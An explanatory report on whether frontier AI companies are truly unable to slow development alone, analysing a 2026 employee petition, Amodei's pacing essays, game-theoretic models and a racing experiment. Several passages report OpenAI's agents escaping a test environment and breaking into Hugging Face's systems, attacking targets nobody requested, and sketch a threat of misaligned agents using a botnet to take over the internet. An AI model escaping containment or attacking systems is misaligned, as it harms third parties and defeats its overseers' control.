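# Are AI developers unable to slow down, or do they say so to justify speed?

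## The claim that no AI developer can slow down alone

A small number of companies build the world's most capable AI systems, and many people who work at them fear that the technology may soon advance faster than anyone can control it. They mostly keep going anyway, arguing that if one company slowed down, it would fall behind, its rivals would carry on, and nothing would change. This report calls that argument the compulsion claim, meaning that competition leaves a developer no real choice but to keep its pace. Much policy depends on whether the claim is right. If it is, asking a single company to hold back is futile, and only an agreement or a law will work. Otherwise, the companies are choosing their speed and can be held responsible for it.

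More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, signed a petition titled "Pacing the Frontier", released on 28 July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). They wrote that each company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing, which means limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up, without halting development. The full text is in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

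Six weeks later the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, made the claim on behalf of a country. "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," Bessent said on 8 September, in a remark that Axios quoted in *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. The occasion, according to *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026), was an event of the news site Breitbart. The employees and Bessent share a premise and draw opposite conclusions from it. The employees want a way for everyone to slow down together, should it come to that, and Bessent wants to keep going. (By November Bessent was promoting a US–China dialogue on shared AI risks, as *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports, while still describing the two countries as competitors.)

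The employees wrote of pressure, which is a weaker claim than some retellings suggest. Axios, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, reported it as a claim that no lab "can afford to" slow alone. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, wrote in a comment that Mowshowitz reproduces that no individual actor "is willing to stop unilaterally". None of these statements quite means that a lab cannot slow down alone, because people can resist pressure and accept heavy losses for a good enough reason, and unwillingness is a choice.

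The claim concerns only a few companies. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded, makes Claude. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes Gemini. Meta, the owner of Facebook, has its own models, as does SpaceX, which took over Elon Musk's company xAI. In China, developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of their models for anyone to download and run. *Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the petition's signatory list that the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved on the first day, has 533 names from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. SpaceX was missing, as Mowshowitz noticed. The companies would also face different risks in a slowdown. Google and Meta have enormous advertising businesses to fall back on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic depend on AI sales and investors' money.

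### What "cannot" means

Taken literally, the claim that no AI developer can slow down alone is false. Axios reported that OpenAI paused part of its model development in the summer of 2026, after its own AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. So developers can stop, at least for a while. When they say they can't, they mean that stopping would have a consequence they find unacceptable, and it matters a great deal which consequence they mean.

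The most obvious cost of slowing down alone is lost revenue. The sums at stake are huge. Bloomberg Government's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in June 2026, and Axios estimates that roughly 40% of the stock market now depends on AI. Whether the lost revenue is worth accepting depends on what slowing down would achieve. Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, as Axios reported. Someone who accepts a figure anywhere near that can hardly say that the expense of slowing down leaves them no choice.

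Losing the lead also hurts only the company, unless the company needs its lead for something that matters to other people. Anthropic says it does, reasoning in a passage that Lawfare quotes that if powerful AI "is coming regardless", it is better to have safety-focused labs at the frontier than to leave it to others. This could excuse a fast pace, but it also obliges the company to use its lead for safety at some point, because the lead has no safety value otherwise. A developer six months ahead could take up to six extra months for safety without falling behind. Mowshowitz doubts that developers will often be willing to "burn the lead" completely.

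A developer that would go out of business if it slowed down is closer to being compelled in the ordinary sense. A company with no other income that misses a generation of models might lose its customers, then its best researchers, then its funding. This is more plausible for OpenAI or Anthropic than for Google. Such a company could be excused for refusing to risk closure for a trivial gain in safety, but its survival does not justify unlimited risk to others. A drug maker that will go bankrupt unless it sells an untested drug still may not sell it. The threat also depends on the length of the delay. A pause of several weeks is unlikely to bankrupt a company that investors value at close to a trillion dollars, though a pause of two years might.

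Somebody else might also stop the managers from slowing down. If investors could and would replace a chief executive who holds back a profitable model, then the chief executive really is constrained. Responsibility then moves to the investors, but some of it stays with the managers who chose those investors and those terms.

People often misapply antitrust law to this claim. The law restricts agreements between competitors, but it doesn't ordinarily forbid a company to delay its own model for its own reasons. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, in a comment on the petition that Mowshowitz quotes, mentions antitrust issues as an obstacle to coordinating a slowdown. Antitrust may therefore help to explain why companies don't slow down together, but it doesn't support the claim that one of them can't slow down alone.

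Developers who say they cannot slow down may mean that slowing down would achieve nothing, because a rival would fill the gap. Anthropic (2026) made this argument in the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary rules for handling catastrophic risks, released on 24 February. Anthropic wrote that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong safeguards, the world could end up less safe, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the responsible ones would lose the ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

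If slowing down alone would achieve nothing, that is a stronger excuse for not doing it than any cost, because a cost has to be weighed against benefits and here there would be none. But slowing down is futile only if rivals could reach the same capabilities at about the same time without the company's help, and if the company's own progress is not part of what drives them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the second condition in the case of states, arguing that racing makes opponents more likely to race as well. Futility is also a matter of degree, because if rivals would offset only part of a delay, the company's restraint still gains the remaining time.

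### True, sincere and convenient

Arguments about the claim that no AI developer can slow down alone tend to confuse three questions: whether it is true, whether the speaker believes it, and whether the speaker profits from it. The first depends on rivals and markets, and the second on what the speaker thinks and does in private. A yes to one doesn't settle the others, and all three answers can be yes. For example, a company might be right that its rivals would take any ground it gave up, believe this with good reason, and earn billions by acting on it.

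Critics often infer that a warning is false because the company giving it would profit. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* does this, although it is about safety regulation and not pace. It argues that only rich companies could afford the independent testing Amodei recommends, so acting on his fears would conveniently crush the competition. In August, Amodei said in Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones, and pointed to exemptions for firms below a certain revenue or a certain spending on training. Whichever of them is right about who gains, the dangers could be exactly as Amodei describes them or imaginary. The charge of "doom marketing" that critics have long made against Anthropic also leaves that question open, even though the company proposed a conditional global slowdown only days after filing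 to go public, as Bloomberg Government reported.

A company that would race whatever its rivals did may still be right that they won't stop. Its sincerity is then open to doubt because, although it believes the claim, the claim is not why it races.

Sincerity also belongs to individuals rather than to companies as a whole. Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher whose name is on the saved copy of the July petition, left in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Hubinger publicly backed Coxon on the danger, according to Axios, but also expressed a belief that Anthropic was trying its best. The two had worked for the same employer and agreed about the risk, but they disagreed about whether the company's conduct was defensible. A statement that is sincere when one developer makes it can also become an excuse for another. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by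 the AI governance research organisation GovAI, welcomes Anthropic's new policy as more honest than a commitment the company would not have kept, but raises the concern that other developers will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Three games that look alike

Whether competition forces developers to race depends on what each of them wants. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, can show why. If two developers each choose between restraint and racing, there are four possible outcomes, which a developer can rank from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers show only the order of preference, not how much better one outcome is than another. Each table below shows one developer's ranking; the rival's ranking is the same with the roles reversed.

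**Prisoner's dilemma**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 3 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 2 |

In each column, racing scores higher than restraint, by 4 to 3 if the rival restrains and by 2 to 1 if the rival races. Both developers therefore race and get 2 each, although joint restraint would have given them 3 each. In the story behind the name, as Oye (1985) tells it in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, two prisoners each do better by informing on the other, but both end up with longer sentences than if they had kept quiet.

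This is the usual picture of the AI race. Axios calls the developers' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and the RAND researchers Abraham, Kavner and Moon use the same label in the title of *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Trust doesn't help in this situation, because even a developer that is certain of its rival's restraint does better by racing. Something has to change the payoffs, such as a binding rule, meaning a legal requirement that a government can enforce on every developer it covers. The threat of retaliation can have some of the same effect if the two sides expect to meet again and again and each can see what the other is doing.

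**Stag hunt**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 4 | 1 |
| **Race** | 3 | 2 |

This game swaps two of the payoffs, so a developer's best choice depends on what its rival does. Restraint is now best if the rival restrains (4 rather than 3), but racing is still best if the rival races (2 rather than 1). The name "stag hunt" comes from Rousseau's example of hunters who can catch a deer only if all of them keep their posts, while any one of them can run off after a rabbit. They all prefer the deer, so a hunter leaves only out of fear that another is about to.

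Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a race between states to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, is a trust dilemma. They reason that if the technology is powerful enough to be worth racing for, then racing for it risks war between great powers, loss of control over the system, and a dangerous concentration of power at home. A state that understood this would not want to build superintelligence as long as its rival held off.

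How much trust a stag hunt requires depends on the size of the payoffs as well as their order. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, joint restraint is worth 10 to each side, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and restraint alone 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Restraint is the better bet whenever *p* is above 1/9, so a state could think its rival will quite likely race and still sensibly hold back. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, the game would still be a stag hunt, but *p* would have to exceed 1/2. In either case, a side that keeps announcing that it will never slow down lowers the other side's *p*.

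**Deadlock**

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrain** | 2 | 1 |
| **Race** | 4 | 3 |

In a deadlock, as in the prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever its rival does. But in a deadlock both sides also prefer a race, which they score at 3, to joint restraint, which they score at 2. Stanford's *Other Dilemmas* gives the example of arms control talks that fail because neither country wants to disarm. A developer in this position can accurately say that it would lose by slowing down alone, but it would be leaving out that it doesn't want everyone to slow down either.

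A coordination trap is a situation in which each developer would rather all slow down than all race, but expects to lose by slowing alone. The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt both qualify, because joint restraint beats a mutual race (3 against 2 in the prisoner's dilemma, 4 against 2 in the stag hunt) and restraint alone is the worst outcome. Deadlock does not qualify, because the developers prefer a mutual race to joint restraint and so would gain nothing from an agreement to slow down. Oye adds that if even one side prefers the mutual race, coordination can't benefit both. This makes it hard to judge the industry as a whole, since one developer may honestly want a joint slowdown and be unable to get it because another prefers to race.

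In all three games, a developer's worst outcome is to hold back while its rival races. Some people would dispute that. If a race is likely to end in a catastrophe that spares nobody, adding a second reckless project may be worse than coming second to a reckless rival. Game theorists call this game chicken, after two drivers who speed towards each other and would each rather swerve than crash. Lichbach (1990), in *When Is an Arms Rivalry a Prisoner's Dilemma?*, treats it as one of the four standard models of an arms rivalry, alongside the three above. In chicken, a developer that expects its rival to race should hold back, contrary to the compulsion claim.

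So which game the developers are in depends a lot on how dangerous they think the race is. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models this for competing states by allowing winning to do a state more harm than good. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 participants play a similar game in pairs. In each round, players chose between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more. Every Unsafe choice also raised a player's own risk of a setback if they won or tied, up to a ceiling of 10%, 60% or 90%. Each round by itself is a deadlock, but the accumulating risk turns the whole race into a dilemma.

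The players did not respond to the danger as the experimenters had predicted. Unsafe play was about as common under the 90% ceiling as under the 60% one. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind rather than ahead. The researchers looked for these patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas an AI catastrophe would affect everybody. Still, the results are some evidence that people in a race pay more attention to their rival than to the hazard.

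The choice of game also affects who gets blamed. In a coordination trap nobody is at fault, since everybody wants the better outcome but the situation prevents it. The prisoner's dilemma is therefore an attractive description for the people it describes. Wagner made a related complaint about the study of war in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983). Scholars had used the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt to argue that conflict comes from the lack of a world government rather than from governments' aggressive aims, and Wagner thought both games were usually poor models of the problem. Oye turned the warning into a rule of thumb: "When you observe conflict, think Deadlock". This is a reasonable first guess but no more than that, because all three games can end with both sides racing.

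There are three explanations for why developers say they cannot slow down. They may be trapped, and would accept a joint slowdown if one were possible. The claim may be self-serving, because the speaker prefers the race or benefits from having an excuse for it. Or developers and governments may be mistaken about their rivals. In a perceptual dilemma, both sides prefer mutual restraint, but each believes the other prefers to gain an advantage, so each prepares for a deadlock that does not exist.

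## The case that developers are trapped

The fullest statements of the case that developers are trapped come from inside the companies. "Pacing the Frontier", the July petition, sets out the case in three short paragraphs, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The signatories write that leading AI companies think they may be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They say society may therefore "need the option to buy time". They then describe the competitive pressure against slowing down alone and ask for tools to pace everyone at once.

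The copy that akrolsmir saved on the first day lists 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. A few worked outside the four big employers, at companies including Microsoft, Amazon and the start-up Thinking Machines. The total had grown to 1,386 by mid-September, the figure cited in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). Most employees did not sign. One estimate in Mowshowitz's post, based on LinkedIn headcounts, is that 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's signed, although the rate was much higher among senior researchers. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the petition as companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios.

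Signing the petition commits nobody to slowing down. Signers ask for tools that someone might use later, and OpenAI, in its endorsement, places the need for them "at some point in the future". A person who wants full speed today could sincerely sign it. The petition is therefore decent evidence that many insiders find it very hard to slow down alone, but weaker evidence that they, let alone their employers, would accept a joint slowdown.

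A coordination trap requires both pressure to move fast and a preference for slowing down together, and some signatories described both in their comments. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that competitive pressure "rewards whichever company or country is willing to move fastest". Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared that in an international race "no nation will win, and we will all lose together", which is a reason to prefer joint restraint to a joint race. At least one company has stated that preference. Lawfare quotes a market leader as expecting that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. Fudan University, summarising a proposal for this kind of conditional pause, justifies the condition with the familiar argument that stopping alone is harmful to the developer and futile.

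### Amodei's three steps

Amodei went further than the petition in September, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must now slow the rate at which they improve their models. Nolan (2026) reported the essay on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, soon voiced support.

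Two developments had changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer, AI had been advancing much faster, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. And in the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

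The essay also answers an old objection to slowing down, "what would you do with the extra time?" Amodei thinks this was a good objection in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little about those dangers from them. Current models show such behaviour, and Amodei thinks studying it for an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

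The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. **One company.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that others can check whether it keeps its promises. Anthropic committed to this alone.
2. **Democratic countries.** Developers there agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this is legally difficult, and Amodei asked the US government for an antitrust waiver.
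3. **The world.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as that is possible, and take seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic has committed unilaterally to being inspected, but it leaves limits on speed to agreements. One would expect this from a trapped company, because slowing down alone would make it fall behind, while inspection would set it back much less and make a joint slowdown easier to trust. Amodei presents coordination as the way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". But one would also expect this plan from a company that wanted to be seen to act without losing any speed, so the plan alone is not enough to tell which kind of company Anthropic is.

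*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, is harder to reconcile with the idea that no developer can slow down alone. Amodei calls a complete stop "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But Amodei believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". So at some level of danger, Anthropic would stop without waiting for anyone else. Amodei also concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field", so some of the pressure on Anthropic's rivals comes from Anthropic. If so, slowing down alone would achieve something, though perhaps not enough.

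### When two firms would rather slow down

Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, wrote their September paper in response to this debate. They ask under what conditions firms that care only about profit would slow to a safe pace without government involvement.

The model has two firms. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. Safety also advances, at a fixed rate *g* between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger as long as neither firm's capability exceeds the level of safety. Once the more capable firm passes that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the risk grows or stays the same as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

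A firm's profit at any moment is e^(α*A* − β*B*), where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. α measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profit, and β how much its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume α is larger than β, so both firms earn more when they advance together. Firms discount future profits at rate *r*.

In the model, the danger depends only on the more capable firm, which leads to a pure form of the futility argument. If two firms are equally capable and one will race no matter what, the other cannot reduce the danger by slowing down and would only fall behind.

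Now suppose that the firms are level with each other and with safety. If both move at speed *g*, they keep exactly to the safe limit, which Fudenberg and Koh call pacing. There is no danger, profits grow at the rate *g*(α − β), and each firm's future is worth

1 / (*r* − *g*(α − β))

times its current annual profit. If both race, profits grow faster, at the rate α − β, but the firms may lose everything. The danger changes as the race goes on, so Fudenberg and Koh summarise it as an "effective hazard", the constant rate of disaster that would make the race worth the same to the firms. With *h* for the effective hazard, racing is worth

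1 / (*r* − (α − β) + *h*).

Pacing is at least as good as racing when the bottom line of its fraction is no larger. The *r* cancels, which leaves

*h* ≥ (1 − *g*)(α − β).

The left-hand side is the danger that the two firms avoid by pacing, and the right-hand side is the profit growth they give up. For example, suppose safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5) and α − β is 0.1, so that profits grow by about 10% a year in a race. The threshold is then 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance of disaster each year. With a discount rate of 0.3, pacing is worth 4 years of current profit. A race is worth about 4.35 years if the hazard is 3%, and about 3.57 if it is 8%. Below 5% the firms are in a deadlock, and neither would accept an offer of joint restraint, however trustworthy.

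When the hazard is above 5% a year, both firms want joint pacing, but they may not get it. If a firm is ahead of a rival that always races, slowing to the safe pace means giving up (1 − *g*)α of profit growth. Each firm recovers part of that loss only when both slow, because its rival's progress then reduces its profits less quickly. Slowing alone is therefore worthwhile only if the hazard is above (1 − *g*)α, which is 10% a year if α is 0.2 and β is 0.1.

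| Effective hazard in this example | Stable behaviour | The firms' situation |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% a year | Only racing | Deadlock: both prefer the race |
| 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing | Coordination trap: both prefer pacing, but each races if the other always will |
| Above 10% a year | Only pacing | A leader gains by slowing for a while, even if its rival never does |

"Stable" here means that neither firm could do better by changing only its own behaviour. The percentages come from invented values of α, β and *g*, and nobody knows the real ones. Only the order of the three ranges applies to real developers. They are trapped only in the middle range, where the danger is great enough that they would rather not race, but not great enough to make one of them stop alone. This makes it hard to argue both that the danger is extreme and that the leading company can't slow down alone.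 Amodei's statement that Anthropic would stop if safe AI proved impossible fits the top range.

In the middle range, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do, as in a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case, with different values, in which a firm has a small lead and has just reached the safety limit. It can keep racing, which is worth 0.3448 on their scale, or pace while its rival catches up. If the rival then keeps racing, pacing is worth 0.3396, about 1.5% less than racing. If the rival paces too, the same formulas give about 0.370, about 7% more than racing. The leader should therefore pace if it thinks there is more than about a one in six chance that its rival will too. Real stakes may not be so lopsided, but the case shows that a firm can be in a real trap and still be wrong to race.

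The threat of a permanent race can also keep both firms pacing. Both pace as long as neither has ever broken the arrangement, and both race forever if one does. Fudenberg and Koh prove that this works whenever the firms prefer joint pacing to joint racing, as long as the hazard never rises above the upper threshold. So in their model, firms can sometimes escape a trap without a binding rule. Deadlock is harder to escape. If the hazard is below the lower threshold and the firms are impatient enough, firms that start level will always race, whatever they threaten or promise.

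Faster safety progress makes pacing easier because the firms give up less growth by staying within the safe limit. In the worked example, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the threshold for preferring joint pacing from 5% to 1% a year. But pacing can come too late. When capability is already well past safety, the firms would have to pause until safety caught up, and during the pause they would still be in danger and their profits would not grow. At a constant hazard of 8%, the two firms in the example would accept a pause of up to about a year. If safety needed longer to catch up, they would keep racing, even though they would have preferred to pace from the start.

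### Models that rivals cannot see

Threats work only if each firm can tell when the other has sped up. AI developers can often see each other's released products but not the models they use internally, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model and releasing it, during which a firm can race without its rival knowing. If the delay is six months and safety advances at half speed, a firm that cheats gains three months of full-speed progress before its rival can respond, and it keeps that lead.

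The firms can tolerate a longer delay when the hazard is higher. In the worked example, any delay makes joint pacing unsustainable at a hazard of exactly 5%. At 6%, the firms can sustain it with a delay of up to about ten months, and at 8%, up to about three and a half years. Pacing survives any delay if the hazard is above the upper threshold, but below the lower threshold it fails however open the firms are. Racing remains a stable outcome whatever the delay.

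This gives Amodei's embedded evaluators a purpose beyond good publicity. As Fudenberg and Koh point out, they would shorten the delay by reporting on internal models before release. This would help most when developers are in a trap and only slightly prefer restraint, but it would not help in a deadlock, where developers race even when they can see what the others are doing.

The model probably understates the problem of hidden AI systems, since it treats them as harmless until release. The Hugging Face break-in showed that an internal system can cause damage before any rival knows it exists. Such a system can also speed up the research that produces the next one.

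### What people did in a race

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms calculate perfectly, which real managers do not. Fernández Domingos and Han, whose racing game came out in July 2026, watched people make a similar choice for money, between Safe development and a faster Unsafe kind. In each round, each player earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If their choices differed, the Unsafe player got 2.4 points and the Safe player 0.6. A game lasted at least five rounds, with a 20% chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so the average was nine rounds. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

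A player who won or tied risked a setback that wiped out everything they had earned. The probability of a setback reached its maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% only for a player who had never chosen Safe. Two players who always chose Safe could therefore expect 59 points each, 9 from the rounds and 50 from the prize. Two who always chose Unsafe could each expect 68 points (18 + 50) multiplied by the chance of avoiding a setback.

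| Average points for a player | 10% ceiling | 60% ceiling | 90% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Both always Unsafe | 61.2 | 27.2 | 6.8 |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | 109.4 | 48.6 | 12.2 |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | 5.4 | 5.4 | 5.4 |

For players who stick to one choice throughout, the 10% version is a deadlock, because racing is better whatever the rival does and racing together yields slightly more than restraint together (61.2 against 59). The 60% and 90% versions are stag hunts. A ceiling between about 13% and 51% would have produced a prisoner's dilemma. The rules, the prize and the rivalry are the same in every version, so the type of game depends only on the danger to the players.

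People responded to the danger much less than these figures suggest they should. From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time under the 10% ceiling and 56% of the time under each of the two higher ceilings. Fernández Domingos and Han were wrong in their prediction about the higher ceilings, and also in expecting a player's appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe play. They added the 10% version after seeing that people were not behaving as expected.

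The after-the-fact findings that players were more likely to choose Unsafe after a rival did and when they were behind come from regressions on 2,888 decisions. After a rival chose Unsafe, the odds that a player would choose Unsafe in the next round roughly doubled. In the type of regression the researchers had planned, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others, this association was smaller and just missed statistical significance (p = 0.057). Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the results as cause and effect, since every choice depends on the whole history of the game.

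Still, under the 60% ceiling, two players could have earned 59 points each by always choosing Safe, yet players chose Unsafe more than half the time, as people in a trap would. But they were strangers who could not talk or make an agreement, and the prize was 100 points, worth £2. The heads of AI companies know each other, can speak in public, and have lawyers and governments to help them. The experiment is better evidence that people race when nothing restrains them than that they are unable to stop.

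### Who bears the danger

In both the model and the experiment, whether a race is a trap depends on how much danger the racers themselves expect to bear, not on the harm to anyone else. A profit-seeking firm that expected to survive a disaster and keep selling afterwards would have little reason to want a joint slowdown, however many other people the disaster hurt. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took social losses into account.

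This means a trap requires a higher level of risk than it may seem to. A 10% chance of disaster over a decade, a figure Hubinger thinks is too low for human extinction, is about 1% a year, far below the 5% at which firms in the worked example would begin to prefer pacing. Rapid growth raises that threshold. If racing together raised α − β to 0.5, the firms would prefer pacing only if the hazard were at least 25% a year. A company that considered only profits could therefore believe all its researchers' warnings and still prefer to race.

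The researchers are in a different position because they and their families would die in an extinction, and no profit growth would make up for that. So a company's employees can be in a trap while the company, as a business, is in a deadlock. In that case, the signatories of the July petition would be sincere, but the petition would be a poor guide to what their employers would do if Washington offered them a joint slowdown. Chief executives such as Amodei are in both positions, since they share the danger and are also responsible for the profits.

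The AI industry has more than two competitors. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026), a working paper on coordination failures, gives conditions under which any number of competitors end up in a bad outcome. If each does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would be better off if all held back, then all of them race and end up worse off than if they had held back. This result follows logically from the conditions, but whether AI developers meet them is an empirical question. Dasdan claims only that AI development is a trap of this kind when they do.

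Extra competitors generally make the trap harder to leave. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the most advanced firm sets the danger for both, so with six firms any one could undo the restraint of the other five. Each firm would also have five rivals to watch, and a threat to race forever would punish the four that kept their word as well as the one that broke it. Real developers also differ from one another, unlike the model's two firms. A company with a large advertising business and one that depends on investors' money may face different values of α and β, and so fall on opposite sides of the threshold. An agreement among companies in democratic countries, Amodei's second step, would then gain only as much time as the best developer outside it needed to catch up.

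## The case that race claims serve those who make them

An AI company can use the claim that it must beat its rivals to argue against regulation and justify its speed. It can also use talk of a race to argue that everyone must slow down together, which may lead to a rule that stops rivals from catching up. Critics accuse the companies of both, sometimes at the same time, although a company that wants to escape regulation has little reason to ask for more of it.

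The first accusation comes mostly from people who want stricter rules. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson write that an arms race either puts real pressure on AI labs or gives "a convenient alibi to labs that deprioritize safety". They quote Senator Ted Cruz, who would rather outrace China than "saddle" developers with European-style rules, and a trade association leader who defended a ten-year ban on state AI laws as important in the race. These examples are good evidence that politicians and lobbyists use the race to argue against regulation, but none of the people quoted on this point runs an AI lab, so the examples don't show how often labs do the same.

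The second accusation comes from both right and left. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, accuses Amodei of "regulatory capture". Sacks, who wants fewer rules, means that Anthropic uses fear of AI to obtain rules that only Anthropic can easily follow. The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) extends the charge to the antitrust waiver, which it treats as a request to form a cartel. On the left, Noah (2026) argues in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI* that the country needs regulation but should not let Anthropic and OpenAI design it.

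The two accusations predict different behaviour. In the table, a moat is a barrier that protects a company from competitors.

| What the company faces | If the race is an excuse for speed | If the slowdown is a moat |
|---|---|---|
| A law that binds every developer | Opposes it | Supports it, if rivals would find it harder to obey |
| An exemption for small firms | Has little reason to care | Opposes it |
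| A limit that falls mainly on the leader | Opposes it if leading | Opposes it if leading |
| A checkable offer by rivals to slow down | Finds reasons to refuse | Accepts, if the terms preserve its position |

A company's support for a binding law counts against the first accusation, even if it fits the second. Lobbying against compulsory audits would support the first and count against the second. A critic who treats support for a law as proof that the company wants to keep out rivals, and opposition as proof of greed, holds a theory that nothing the company does could contradict. A company might still be guilty of both on different issues, resisting one rule that would slow it down and supporting another that would burden its rivals, so it makes sense to judge its position on each rule separately.

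### Racing is not proof of a race

Arbel and Tokson think getting ahead in AI is worth much less than the people racing suppose. Unlike a race, military competition in AI has no finish line, so a lead lasts only until the other side catches up, which may not take long. OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024 and kept its methods quiet. But the release showed rivals that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Rivals can also train their models on a leader's outputs, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of doing this through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

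Arbel and Tokson conclude that a leader who speeds up often makes competitors speed up too. If they are right, the leader has more influence over the general pace than the claim that developers are forced to race implies, because slowing down would leave followers with less to copy. But because knowledge leaks to rivals, a lead is also easy to lose. A developer that stopped could expect rivals to catch up soon, although they would have to make their own discoveries to move ahead.

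Some technological leads do last for decades. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where know-how and industrial capacity have kept competitors behind. In AI, the best argument for a lasting lead is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and a small advantage compounds. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because they expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity. Later evidence has weakened this part of their May essay the most. By November, according to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier. Rivals have similar tools, so the lead may still not last, but a lead of a few months now represents more progress than it used to.

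Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, makes a more general objection on the blog worldspiritsockpuppet. Many companies are building AI very fast, she argues, but this does not show that going fast is the best selfish strategy for any of them. In her analogy, chess champions play fiercely at an event where all the prizes are for checkers. They are certainly playing chess, but this is a mistake because there is no prize for it. Grace cares about the difference because people use the race to justify imposing huge risks on others and giving up on coordination. Both justifications require that the incentives favour racing, not just that people are racing.

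Grace also compares AI developers to cities that hurry to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies get one, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. If the horses contain soldiers, no city should want the biggest one.

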